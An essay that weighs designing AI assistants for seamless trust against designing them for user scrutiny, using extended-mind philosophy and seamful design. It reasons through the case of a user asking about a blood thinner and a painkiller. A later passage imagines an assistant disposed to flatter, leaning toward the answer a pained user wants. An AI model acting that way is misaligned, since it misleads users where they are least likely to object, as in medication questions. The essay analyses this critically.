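# Whether AI assistants should be designed for seamless trust or for deliberate scrutiny

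## The design choice and the ideas behind it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, usually by running a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a vast body of writing. People ask it for advice and for facts they have forgotten or never knew. Often they cannot check the answer on the spot, or checking would take the effort they hoped to save. Developers therefore have to choose how users should treat an answer. They can try to make the assistant dependable enough that people can act on its answers without checking, as they act on their own memories. Or they can design it to keep people evaluating, for instance by showing how uncertain an answer is, asking for the user's own view first, or slowing the user down before a serious step.

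Either choice can go wrong. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out that people who trust a capable assistant too little lose its benefits, while people who trust it too much may depend on it where that is unsafe, hand over private information or be manipulated. Both camps want to protect users from false answers, but they disagree about whether that protection should come from the assistant's reliability or the user's attention.

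Suppose Ruth, who has a poor memory and takes a blood thinner, asks her assistant what dose her doctor set and whether she can take a new painkiller with it. The assistant has the dose on file because Ruth had it record the doctor's instruction at her appointment. Nobody has ever told Ruth or the assistant whether she can take the painkiller, so the assistant has to generate an answer. Both replies appear on the same screen in the same even tone. Much of the disagreement is about whether Ruth should treat the stored fact and the generated answer alike.

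### Otto's notebook

The most ambitious argument for letting Ruth rely on her assistant without questioning it starts in the philosophy of mind. *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's mind, and not only an aid to it. This idea is now known as cognitive extension. The paper's rule of thumb is that if a process outside the head would count as thinking if it happened inside, it counts as thinking.

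Clark and Chalmers compare two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. It is reliably available, easy to consult, and guides what he does. In their view, it makes no difference by itself that the entry is outside his skull.

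Clark and Chalmers accept an awkward consequence of their argument. Twin Otto is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. On their account, he therefore falsely believes that the museum is on 51st Street. If Ruth's assistant plays the same role for her as the notebook does for Otto, a wrong dose in its records is her mistake even before she asks about it.

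A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms the belief about 53rd Street when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark answers that one could equally describe Inga as believing only that her memory holds the address, but nobody does because the extra step explains nothing. Other philosophers accept that thought depends heavily on tools but still place the mind inside the head, a view called embedded cognition. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, illustrates the difference with a lost phone. If the phone was part of your memory, losing it is like losing some neurons, whereas if it was only a support, the loss may be distressing but leaves your mental machinery intact.

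The difference can also affect who is to blame. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine a recruitment consultant whose AI system turns out to discriminate between candidates by gender or ethnicity. If we treat the system as a mere tool, responsibility seems to fall on its developer, but if we treat it as part of her mind, the biased decisions look like her own.

Philosophers still disagree about which cases count as extended minds. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute and reports the philosopher Ned Block's remark that the extended mind thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers published it but has since become true because of smartphones. A developer doesn't have to settle whether the assistant is part of Ruth's mind or just a very good tool, but somebody has to decide how she should treat its answers.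 This literature explains unusually precisely what treating them like memories would involve.

### The trust-and-glue conditions

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case. Philosophers refer to these tests as the trust-and-glue conditions, though they dispute whether the last of them belongs on the list:

- Regular use. Where the notebook has something relevant in it, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
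- Easy availability. He can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement. When he finds an entry, he accepts it straight away.
- Past endorsement. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Regular use and easy availability are compatible with scrutiny. Suppose Ruth always has the assistant in her pocket and consults it before every pill, and it makes her compare each answer with the label on the bottle. She does not endorse its answers automatically, and the designer meant her not to. This conflicts explicitly with Clark's later version of the conditions, in which retrieved information should "not usually be subject to critical scrutiny" and the user should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. An assistant designed to keep people evaluating its output therefore fails the test.

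Clark's wording allows exceptions. He writes "usually", and he asks for endorsement that is "more-or-less" automatic. People sometimes doubt a clear memory, for example when it conflicts with what is in front of them, without concluding that the memory was never part of their mind. So the condition rules out routine checking but allows a check when something looks wrong.

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these tests, except for someone unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark later ruled out mobile access to Google specifically because users don't automatically endorse its results. Phones have since met the availability test. An assistant typically gives one finished answer, while a search engine offers a page of rival sources to choose from. Users can therefore fall into automatic endorsement much more easily with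 an assistant, whether or not its answers deserve it.

Ruth's two questions differ in whether she has already endorsed the answer. She heard the dose from her doctor, accepted it and had the assistant keep it, so the record closely resembles Otto's notebook. The answer about the painkiller has never passed through her mind. Someone who requires past endorsement can therefore let her treat the dose as a memory, but not the generated answer. Clark and Chalmers call the requirement arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and Clark's later list drops it. They also allow that another person could, in rare cases, hold some of one's beliefs, as when one partner in a couple serves as the other's memory. A defender of seamless assistants could apply this idea to generated answers, but it depends on a high degree of trust, which a developer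 would have to earn.

### Two meanings of transparency

Phenomenal transparency means that the user stops noticing the tool. It is separate from automatic endorsement, which concerns what the user does with an answer. Wheeler draws on an observation by the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty that a carpenter whose hammering goes well is aware of the job and not the hammer, and a blind person skilled with a cane feels the pavement through it without attending to the cane. The transparency ends when the hammer breaks and the carpenter looks at it as an object and a problem.

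In discussions of AI, "transparent" more often means that people can see how a system works, which is nearly the reverse of going unnoticed in use. "Explainability" is a clearer word for this. Wheeler points out that a device can have either property without the other. A broken device may be easy to understand yet take up most of its user's attention, while one that works smoothly may go unnoticed even though its inner workings are impenetrable. Language models can easily end up like the second device. Demands for "transparent AI" can therefore conflict, since an explanation that a user has to stop and read makes the assistant more noticeable.

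Some philosophers treat phenomenal transparency as necessary for cognitive extension. Wheeler quotes Carter, Clark and Palermos, who write that mind-extending tools should normally bypass slow, deliberate attention. Naeem and Hauser acknowledge in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (2024) that others deny this requirement. Wheeler expects that an assistant one talks to will be harder to overlook than, say, information on a head-mounted display. But the distinction between attention to the tool and scrutiny of its output matters for design, because a user can be fully aware that she is typing to a machine and still accept every answer without question.

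### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one has positive expectations of another, and stresses that reliance does not simply follow from trust. People also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload. Ruth might seriously doubt the painkiller answer but act on it anyway because the pharmacy is closed.

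Philosophers draw a related distinction between reliance and trust. As Manzini and colleagues explain, relying on something involves predicting how it will behave from how it has behaved, whereas trusting someone also involves expectations about that person's goodwill or commitments. Some conclude that trusting a machine is a category error, since it has no commitments to betray. Manzini and colleagues reply that people can trust an assistant in a derived sense, by trusting those who built it, and that many users experience the relationship as one of trust regardless of the philosophical argument. They also separate trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the one who is trusted. An interface can lead people to trust a system that isn't trustworthy, and it is harder for a developer to deserve unquestioning reliance than to win people's trust.

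Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two the misuse and disuse of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues' examples of overreliance include lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. Underreliance gets less news coverage, but if Ruth distrusts a correct record and guesses the dose from a failing memory, she may do herself as much harm.

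Both terms score behaviour by its outcome, which limits their use for the design question. If the painkiller answer is correct, Ruth counts as having relied on it appropriately whether or not she thought it through. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of most existing measures, which cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". That difference matters a great deal to advocates of scrutiny, but may matter much less to advocates of seamless use if the answers are right.

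### Where "seamless" and "seamful" come from

Seamless design lets people use an assistant's output without pausing over the assistant itself. This ambition is older than language models. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article that set out a programme of "ubiquitous computing", the computer scientist Mark Weiser wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." His model was writing, since people take in a street sign without consciously reading it. He also mentioned a car whose shop manual listed 22 electric motors, none of which the driver had any reason to think about. Weiser credited the underlying idea to several thinkers, including Heidegger, who is also the source of the philosophers' example of a hammer that its user stops noticing.

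Weiser's followers turned invisibility into a demand for seamlessness, and he disliked the result. Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, report that he called seamlessness a misleading concept and wanted systems with "beautiful seams". (This is the computer scientist Matthew Chalmers, not David Chalmers, the philosopher who wrote about Otto's notebook.) A seam is a place where a system's limits, or the joins between its parts, show. Mobile phones, for example, display signal strength, which people use to decide where to stand, but hide the handover from one transmitter to the next, which few people want to know about.

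Chalmers and MacColl saw the problem with hiding a seam in their own museum guide in Glasgow, which showed each visitor's position on a shared map. For visitors carrying a handheld device, the position came from ultrasonic sensors, which in testing were within about half a metre half the time and within 1.83 metres 95% of the time. The map still drew an exact point, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres, and users soon realised that the precision was false. The designers concluded that a blurred area might have served people better. An assistant's fluent paragraph about a painkiller carries the same risk of false precision, but Ruth will see no jump to alert her to it.

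Later researchers brought seamful design to machine learning. *Sensible AI* (2022) warns that effortless tools can lead people to use outputs without enough thought. It suggests that a system that shows a doctor a predicted diagnosis could also prompt the doctor to look at similar cases with different diagnoses. This prompt is an example of friction, which is any feature designed to slow or interrupt use so that the user thinks about the output.

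Chalmers and MacColl place the two approaches on a continuum and say that neither end is always right. *PatchLens* (2026) relays a similar point from the researchers Inman and Ribes, that no system reveals everything, so a designer is always choosing which boundaries to open.

### Two replies to Ruth

A seamless assistant would tell Ruth only that her dose is five milligrams with the evening meal. If she asked about the painkiller, it would tell her not to take it with her blood thinner because of the risk of bleeding. She could read each reply in a few seconds.

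A scrutinising assistant would give Ruth the dose and the date of the appointment at which she recorded it, and ask her to compare the dose with the label. Before answering about the painkiller, it might ask whether she knows of any reason to avoid the combination. Then it would give its answer, its source and its degree of confidence, and suggest that she ring the pharmacist. These steps give Ruth several chances to discover a wrong answer, but she also spends ten minutes confirming a right one. Asking what she already knows may be of little use, since she turned to the assistant because she could not remember.

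There are designs in between. Chalmers and MacColl list four policies for presenting uncertain information, which they credit to their colleague Steve Benford. An optimistic system presents everything as if it were correct, so Ruth gets both answers with equal confidence. A pessimistic one presents only information known to be correct, so she gets the dose but no answer about the painkiller. A cautious one gives both answers and marks the one about the painkiller as uncertain. An opportunistic one uses the uncertainty, for instance to make her stop and reflect. If a designer could reveal only one seam to Ruth, a strong candidate would be the line between what her doctor said and what the model generated.

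There are three positions on this choice. The seamless position, which draws on Carter, Clark and Palermos, is that developers should make assistants dependable enough for people to use their answers without questioning them. The scrutinising position is that assistants should stay noticeable enough for people to keep assessing their output. Wheeler argues for this in the case of smart technology. The intermediate position, from Naeem and Hauser, is that people may rely on an assistant without attending to it as long as they would notice if it became unreliable. They call this condition epistemic integration.

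## The case for assistants that users need not question

Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018), in *New humans?*, consider what it takes for a person to know something partly by means of technology, and they think present and future devices could make that possible. Wheeler quotes the chapter's advice to bypass slow attention. The best mind-extending tools, they write, need to join in without being "constantly stopped at the sensory gates and asked to show their invitations and IDs".

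So far, this is only advice for people who want to build mind-extending tools. Wheeler accepts for the sake of argument that such tools must bypass the user's attention, and points out that a good reason to keep a technology noticeable would then be a good reason not to extend minds with it. So anyone who wants seamless assistants needs a separate reason to think that bypassing attention is good for the user.

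### Seeing through the tool

In an earlier book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), which Shores (2012) summarises with long quotations, Clark distinguishes opaque technologies from transparent ones. He describes visiting the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where underground halls built for giant mainframes now held a few laptops. He calls the old machines opaque. An opaque tool keeps causing its users trouble, so they go on attending to it even during routine work and spend much of their effort controlling it. Users stop noticing a transparent tool, such as a carpenter's hammer. A practised writer, for example, thinks about the essay rather than the pen.

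Clark prefers transparent tools because attending to a tool takes attention away from the problem. Many interface designers agree. Wheeler quotes the philosopher Alva Noë on doorknobs: "If you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design."

But a pen doesn't supply information. A writer who ignores her pen still reads over what she has written, and Ruth could likewise forget about her phone while thinking hard about the information it gives her. Clark's other example, the hippocampus, better supports the case for seamless trust because this part of the brain, which is involved in memory, does supply information. Hardly anyone knows how it works, yet people use what they remember without noticing the hippocampus. Extending this example to assistants requires an argument that people can reasonably accept information from outside their heads in the same way.

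### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* bases that argument on the limits of human minds. In a shorter version for the New Statesman, *How much should we trust technology?* (2021), Nguyen writes that "the price of eternal vigilance is mental exhaustion" and that people who questioned every car, app and line of every book would barely be able to act. People lack the time to check everything, and they also can't hold a long chain of reasoning in mind all at once, so anyone who wants to finish one has to accept earlier conclusions without rechecking the grounds for them.

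People already treat their own plans this way. Nguyen borrows an account of intentions from the philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton. Once you have decided to eat at a particular restaurant tonight, you don't reconsider whenever your bank balance changes slightly, but you do if the restaurant catches fire. A plan would be of little use if every small consideration could change it.

Trust, in Nguyen's sense, plays the same role for things outside us. To trust something to do a job is to have an unquestioning attitude that it will. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and also to deflect questions about whether to accept this. Trusting a source of information means taking this attitude toward the information it provides on some subject.

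Trusting without questioning is less reckless than it sounds, because strong enough evidence can still defeat the attitude. If you trust a friend about films but find good reason to think she has one casting detail wrong, you can question that detail and still trust her about the rest. Trust also comes in degrees and is usually limited to a certain domain, so you can trust a doctor about medicine without trusting her to play jazz. Trust is even compatible with general doubts. Nguyen imagines Esi, a scientist who studies how memory fails and knows that her own is fallible. She still trusts her memory as long as she acts on particular memories, such as the time of an appointment, without questioning them.

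Trust is therefore more than reliance. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground to hold her, but she tests every step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Climbers have to learn this kind of trust. A beginner may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be unable to stop worrying. The climbing instructor Arno Ilgner has such climbers jump repeatedly, first from just above their last anchor and then from gradually higher up, until falling bores them. By then they have plenty of evidence that the rope will hold, but they have also stopped thinking about it, so they can concentrate on the climb.

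Nguyen concludes that trust is a way of enlarging one's agency, meaning one's capacity to think and act. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is in the shop buys everything on it without wondering who added what. The list gives each of them direct access to the other's plans. He suggests that all trust, in people or in things, is fundamentally an attempt to make something outside oneself part of one's own efforts. The argument doesn't require the list to be literally part of anyone's mind, so a developer who thinks that minds exist only inside heads can accept all of it.

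In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Record and Miller test the trust-and-glue conditions on a phone with satellite navigation. According to the NDPR review of *Extended Epistemology* (2018), they find that drivers using one don't meet the condition of automatic trust, and that people have responsibilities to check the technology they use, especially when the stakes are high. Nguyen's definition is compatible with some of this. A driver who refuses to turn into a river has questioned one instruction and may trust the next. But if she compares every instruction with the road signs, she relies on the phone without trusting it, like the walker in the muddy field. Record and Miller's point about high stakes also applies to cases like Ruth's question about mixing a painkiller with a blood thinner. That point is about what people ought to do, so evidence of how they behave can't refute it.

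### Betrayed by a rope

Philosophers who think trusting a machine is a category error would say that what Nguyen calls trust is only reliance. They follow Annette Baier, who held that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. If you use a colleague's daily walk past your door as a signal to go and teach, you can be disappointed when he doesn't come, but you could feel betrayed only if he had promised to knock.

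Nguyen accepts Baier's test but thinks objects can pass it. People speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own memory when it begins to fail. Memory can't make promises or feel goodwill, but its failure hurts because it was part of how the person functioned. Nguyen calls this feeling alienation, and counts it as a kind of betrayal or something very close to it. That would explain why a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, while a car whose steering suddenly fails provokes a sharper reaction, because the driver had made the car part of how she moves.

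Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, takes the traditional view that a device that lets you down has only disappointed your expectations. His disagreement with Nguyen is partly about words, since Nguyen agrees that objects are not open to moral criticism and says that his account would matter even if talk of betrayal by objects were a metaphor.

This kind of trust is also hard to restore, which is the more useful point for a developer. After another driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he no longer felt at ease doing so. Ruth might feel a similar unease if a wrong record led her to take the wrong dose, and better accuracy figures would not necessarily remove it.

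### People who cannot easily check

The examples in this literature suggest another argument, based on access. Some people use a tool because they lack the ability they would need to check it.

Wheeler describes devices that let blind people perceive objects at a distance through touch. A camera on the head or shoulder drives an array of vibrators against the skin of the back, abdomen or thigh. After adapting for a short time, users who control the camera themselves can judge how many objects are in front of them and where they are, and can reach out and pick them up. They normally stop feeling the vibrations. Some can make an effort to notice them again, but they stop perceiving the objects while they do. A version that repeatedly drew users' attention to the vibrations would therefore interfere with their perception of the objects.

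Memory loss raises a similar difficulty. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, in a chapter that NDPR summarises, propose that a resource should count as part of someone's thinking only if the person has endorsed its reliability in a way that is itself reliable and not circular. Otto can't do this. Using the notebook to check its own reliability would be circular, and his memory is too poor to use instead. They present this as a puzzle about extended cognition, but it is also a practical problem. A prompt to compare an entry with what he remembers would make Otto rely on the memory that the notebook was meant to replace.

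This argument is strong against checks that require an ability the user lacks, but much weaker against other checks, because Ruth can still read a label or ring a pharmacist. The comparison with canes and vibrating arrays is also too favourable to assistants. A blind person who misjudges a kerb finds out at once, whereas Ruth might take the wrong dose for days before noticing a problem. Her poor memory makes it harder both to check a true record and to notice a false one.

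Even people with ordinary memories can miss such errors. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada, described in New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the original list. They treated the file much as Nguyen says people treat things they trust, and were misled.

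A defender of seamless assistants can reply that someone other than the user should do the checking. The developer can test how the assistant stores and retrieves records, and a pharmacist or relative can occasionally review Ruth's records. Palermos, one of the three authors who want tools to bypass attention, writes in Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* that we must reflect critically on technologies that form our minds, including the values in their design and the laws that support their development. This is consistent with the earlier advice, since people can scrutinise a tool before and between uses without interrupting its user.

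### Letting technology in too easily

Nguyen himself supplies one of the best objections to seamless assistants. Besides the ordinary gullibility of believing whatever anyone says, he describes "agential gullibility", which is being too quick to build new technologies into the way one thinks and acts. This can change people's goals as well as give them false beliefs. Someone who buys a fitness tracker because she wants to be healthy may end up pursuing whatever the tracker scores instead.

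Complex services are also dangerous because other people can change them without the user's knowledge. A search engine steers its users' attention, and the company that runs it keeps adjusting how it does so. It also relies on components from many outside developers, who revise their own work too. In the New Statesman article, Nguyen says that talk of extending the mind may suit simple, predictable objects like paper notebooks, but when he trusts a search engine, he thinks he is outsourcing part of his agency to a process that someone else controls. An assistant built on a language model is more like the search engine, since Ruth's assistant may be running on a new model from one day to the next, while Otto's notebook still contains what he wrote in it.

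The argument from limited minds shows that people must leave most things unquestioned, but it doesn't show that an AI assistant deserves such trust. Ruth could accept the whole argument and still decide to spend her scarce attention on the assistant, while trusting her watch, her husband and the pavement. Nguyen doesn't claim otherwise, and he recommends using the unquestioning attitude with great care. He compares it to open borders between two countries, where removing checks brings both efficiency and vulnerability.

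The defender can answer that even this conditional conclusion rules out making people question an assistant on subjects where it deserves trust. Doing so wastes attention they need elsewhere, as if a climber had to inspect a sound rope at every move. People should take care before they start to trust. Nguyen's definition allows for this, since it describes the state of trusting and leaves open how long someone investigated first. Dependence also doesn't have to mean giving up control of one's own mind. Carter and Levy, in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, argue that any intellectual autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people and on tools.

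Updates make this reply harder to defend. A user who has investigated an assistant knows less about it than she thinks if the developer has since replaced the model. A defender would have to ask developers to keep the assistant's behaviour stable, or to tell users about changes that give them reason to look again. The assistant may also become unavailable. Clark, who according to New Scientist regards handing mental work to devices as neither good nor bad in itself, worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could cut people off from online services they have come to rely on for thinking.

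Pritchard argues that trust requires both a high success rate and what he calls safety, which means that the good outcome could not easily have failed to happen. He would call a parachute reliable but unsafe if it opened 99% of the time but had a design flaw that made it nearly fail on every jump. He puts generative AI in the same category because it is generally accurate but can easily produce falsehoods in surprising ways. In his view, someone whose only basis for a belief is an AI system's output doesn't have knowledge, though someone who also checks may.

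Whether today's assistants fail this test is a question about evidence, but the test itself is also open to dispute. The parachute example doesn't show that safety matters apart from the odds, because nobody should jump with a parachute that fails once in a hundred times, whatever the cause. Pritchard's lottery example separates the two better. You can't know that your ticket has lost just by reflecting on the long odds, although you are almost certainly right. Yet if Ruth's painkiller answer were as unlikely to be wrong as a ticket is to win a national lottery, acting on it would be sensible, whether or not she counted as knowing it. A defender of seamless assistants could therefore aim for a very low chance of error without settling what counts as knowledge. Pritchard allows that future AI might become safe enough to trust in the way we trust objects.

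### A rope that talks

Unlike a climbing rope, an assistant also answers questions, in a way that invites people to treat it as a person. Pritchard argues that to deserve trust as a person does, a speaker must at least present what they believe to be true. He borrows a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, about a schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because it is her job but privately believes in creationism. He thinks pupils who found out would feel she had betrayed their trust. On his account, generative AI doesn't understand what it produces, so it has no beliefs to be sincere about. In this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar, and people who trust it as they would a person are mistaken about what kind of thing it is.

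Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers dispute that language models lack understanding, but the defender doesn't need those researchers to be right. The unquestioning attitude doesn't require the thing relied on to have beliefs or goodwill, and Nguyen applies it to speakers as well as ropes. When his wife shouts that their child has got hold of a knife, he starts running. Pritchard also says that the creationist teacher's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches them, even though she doesn't believe it. If that is right, an assistant's lack of beliefs is not by itself a reason for Ruth not to rely on it for her dose.

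Conversation may change how people come to trust an assistant. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* suggests that simulated understanding and social presence may make people trust a chatbot sooner and feel less need to reason for themselves. A climber gets used to a rope only after it has held somebody, but an assistant's manner could win a user's trust before it has told them anything they can test.

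Flattery further weakens the comparison between an assistant and a rope, because a rope's strength doesn't depend on what the climber hopes. Suppose Ruth is in pain and asks about the painkiller in a way that shows she wants to take it. An assistant disposed to please her would lean towards yes, so it would tend to err where she was least inclined to object. Her experience with it would also be poor evidence of its reliability. Ilgner's climbers learn from each fall because the rope either catches them or doesn't. After a hundred agreeable answers, Ruth might be as untroubled as they are without having tested whether the assistant was right.

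Defenders reply that flattery is a defect in particular assistants and a reason to replace them with better ones. People still trust doctors, although some doctors tell patients what they want to hear. Users can also limit their trust by subject. A user might accept an assistant's record of her medication dose without question but not its opinion of her poems.

That answer is sound, but it means that users can't tell from their own experience when trust is deserved. Someone else has to test for flattery, and Ruth has to trust the testers and the company. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that she should, and recommend "hopeful skepticism" instead. They observe that people would hardly trust a food or a financial investment if nobody really knew how it worked and nobody was accountable for it. Clark's comparison with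 the hippocampus is a fair reply to the first concern, since people trust their memories without understanding how they work. But it doesn't address accountability, because no company owns Ruth's hippocampus or can change it to suit its own interests.

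## The case for assistants that keep users questioning

An assistant could mislead Ruth even if the company behind it had nothing to gain, simply because it sorted the world differently from the way she does. Wheeler rests his case for keeping smart technology noticeable on this possibility. Set out step by step, his argument runs as follows:

1. Devices that rely on machine learning may classify things differently from the people who use them, and some of these differences can do harm.
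2. People who use such a device skilfully and without trouble may stop noticing it. They may then act on its classifications without realising that they would have judged differently, at least until it is too late to put things right.
3. A device that people use in this way is at least on its way to becoming part of their minds. If it does become part of them, its classifications are now their own unconscious beliefs, and others may judge them accordingly.
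4. Designers of such devices should therefore resist the urge to make them disappear in use.

Wheeler's corollary, mentioned earlier, is that designers who take this advice are also choosing not to extend people's minds.

The first two premises are enough to support the conclusion, because someone who thinks the mind is confined to the head can still worry about unknowingly acting on bad classifications. The third premise makes the problem more serious. Suppose Ruth's assistant screens her calls and has learned to treat callers with a certain accent as likely fraudsters, so she stops hearing from them. If the assistant is a tool, it has misled her, but if it is part of her mind, she has become prejudiced, though she would sincerely deny it.

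### The altered cars

Wheeler supports the first premise with a 2013 experiment in image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues took a neural network that had learned to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures. They altered some of the car pictures so slightly that people could not see any difference, and the network classified the altered pictures as not cars. Wheeler acknowledges that engineers can add pictures like these to the network's training, but he compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, which tends to come up again somewhere else.

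This was reasonable evidence at the time, but it doesn't fully support the premise. The researchers searched for alterations that would fool the network. They showed that it distinguished cars from other things in ways no person would, but not how often it misclassifies ordinary photographs. An assistant that writes paragraphs also makes other kinds of mistakes. The lawyers who filed citations invented by a language model illustrate Wheeler's worry better than the altered cars do, because they relied on citations they would have rejected if they had checked them properly.

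Wheeler wants people to be able to check whether a device's verdicts match their own view of the world, but a mismatch does not always mean the device is wrong. Sometimes the user is wrong, and if she then sides with her own judgment, she does worse for having noticed. And if a recruiter shares the bias of the system that ranks her candidates, its rankings will match her own view and she will see nothing to question. Noticing a device protects people only where their judgment is better than its output, or where a mismatch prompts them to find out more.

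The second premise depends on why people fail to notice the technology. Wheeler contrasts his explanation with that of the media theorist Mark Hansen, who thinks digital media escape notice because machines exchange data on timescales too short for consciousness to follow. If that were the only reason, a more visible interface would not help much. Wheeler thinks smart devices can also escape notice for the same reason hammers do, because people become good at using them, and a designer can interrupt that.

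### Music and muzak

The architect Usman Haque wants people to hold something like a conversation with computerised buildings, comparing their own idea of a space with the machine's. He helped to build a room in which a network of sound-sensing units adapted to the movements of the people inside, often developing categories that a human observer would not have used. Wheeler likes the idea of comparing categories, but he doubts that people normally want misunderstandings and arguments with their technology.

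Wheeler explains his alternative by contrasting Muzak with ordinary music. Workplace studies in the 1930s had found that American workers were alert at some times of day and sluggish at others. The Muzak corporation piped calm tunes into workplaces during the alert hours and slightly livelier ones during the sluggish hours, flattening the highs and lows so that people would hear the music without listening to it. The aim was to change how people worked without their realising. Ordinary music also fits in with other activities, but it invites people to listen, without anything having to break first. Wheeler thinks smart technology should sometimes do the same. His practical models are road signs and the spoken directions of a map app, which a driver notices and can disagree with while still driving.

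Wheeler exempts tools that don't carry the risk, especially "dumb" ones. Otto's notebook doesn't classify anything, so on this argument he doesn't need to notice it at all as he uses it. Whether Ruth's assistant is exempt depends on how it presents her doctor's instruction. It does what the notebook does if it shows the instruction exactly as she recorded it, but if a language model rewrites the instruction in a friendlier tone, the dose has passed through the kind of system Wheeler worries about. A designer who wanted to use the exemption could have the assistant display stored records word for word.

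Wheeler's later paper, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, makes the case again without the premise about extended minds. The main example is now a supermarket trolley. Researchers had built one with a display in the handle that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed what shoppers did. Wheeler imagines a version that has learned its own categories and shows them as colours. Shoppers would take in the colours without thinking about them, and some would go home with unhealthy snacks that they believed were good for them. He admits that this is not very frightening, but thinks it is a short step to cases that are.

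Wheeler's remedy has become more modest. He now writes that giving up the idea that good design is transparent is "easier said than done". One reason comes from a study by Reicherts and Rogers, in which a hidden person posed as a conversational program and prompted non-experts about which kind of chart to use for their data. Reicherts and Rogers concluded that such prompting suits problems that are new to the user or badly defined, while a conventional graphical interface suits people who know what they are looking for. Wheeler infers that, leaving aside his worry about classification, an interface that people don't notice is still best for many tasks. Those are also the tasks where people would be most likely to miss a bad classification. He also expects protests against deep learning to have little effect because it works so well. Since people often can't tell why a trained network made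 a particular decision, it is unclear what a more intrusive interface would show them.

Wheeler therefore looks for a "sweet spot" between transparency and intrusion, and finds a candidate in another trolley study. Kalnikaitė and colleagues built a clip-on scanner whose lights showed how far a product had travelled and whether it was organic. A small face showed how the shopper's choices compared with a social norm. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. They checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy. Wheeler takes the slowdown as a sign that the device was open to critical assessment.

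That reading is generous, because the shoppers were reassessing the products, and nothing in the results he describes shows that they would have noticed a wrong light. The face may even count against his argument, since it apparently affected how hard people looked, and a device can influence its users even when it is fully visible.

### Whether a mind-extending tool has to disappear

Wheeler's corollary depends on the assumption that a tool must be phenomenally transparent to extend the mind. In *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022) reject this assumption for four reasons.

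Smart and colleagues start from how scientists decide what belongs to a mechanism. They note that an engineer can establish that a piston is part of a car's engine without asking how anything feels to anyone, and they see no reason why the machinery of thought should be different. They also cite spiders, whose cognition some researchers think extends beyond their bodies. Nobody could settle whether that is true by finding out what a spider notices.

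The third reason is consistency. Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that Otto has to look at his notebook while Inga simply remembers, and replied that a difference in experience shouldn't affect whether something is a belief. It would be odd to dismiss that difference and then insist that another difference in experience matters.

Finally, Smart and colleagues think Wheeler reverses cause and effect. On his account, a mind grows when a tool disappears from attention and shrinks when the tool reappears. Suppose someone's pen breaks while she is doing long multiplication on paper. The pen stops being part of her calculating because it can't write, and she notices it as a result.

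Andrada adds in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition* that skilled people often pay attention to what they are using. She cites a classical guitarist who consciously monitors his movements while performing and plays well. Otto can't completely ignore his notebook either, because he has to read and interpret it.

Naeem and Hauser, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defend the transparency requirement by narrowing it to how someone uses a tool, whether or not she is also aware of it. A practised calculator user can simply get the sum she wants, but a novice has to work out the buttons first. Only the novice's use is opaque in the sense that rules out extension. A blind person who perceives objects through a camera and a vibrating pad on her forehead becomes aware of the device when she perceives it in a mirror, but she still perceives through it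 as smoothly as before.

Wheeler himself came close to this view when he considered people who watch their own brain activity on a screen. If the parts of a mind must be transparent, watching your brain seems to remove it from your mind, which is absurd. To avoid this conclusion, he suggested that the brain is then both transparent and visible. If brains can be both, it is hard to see why assistants couldn't be, and the corollary no longer follows from making a device visible.

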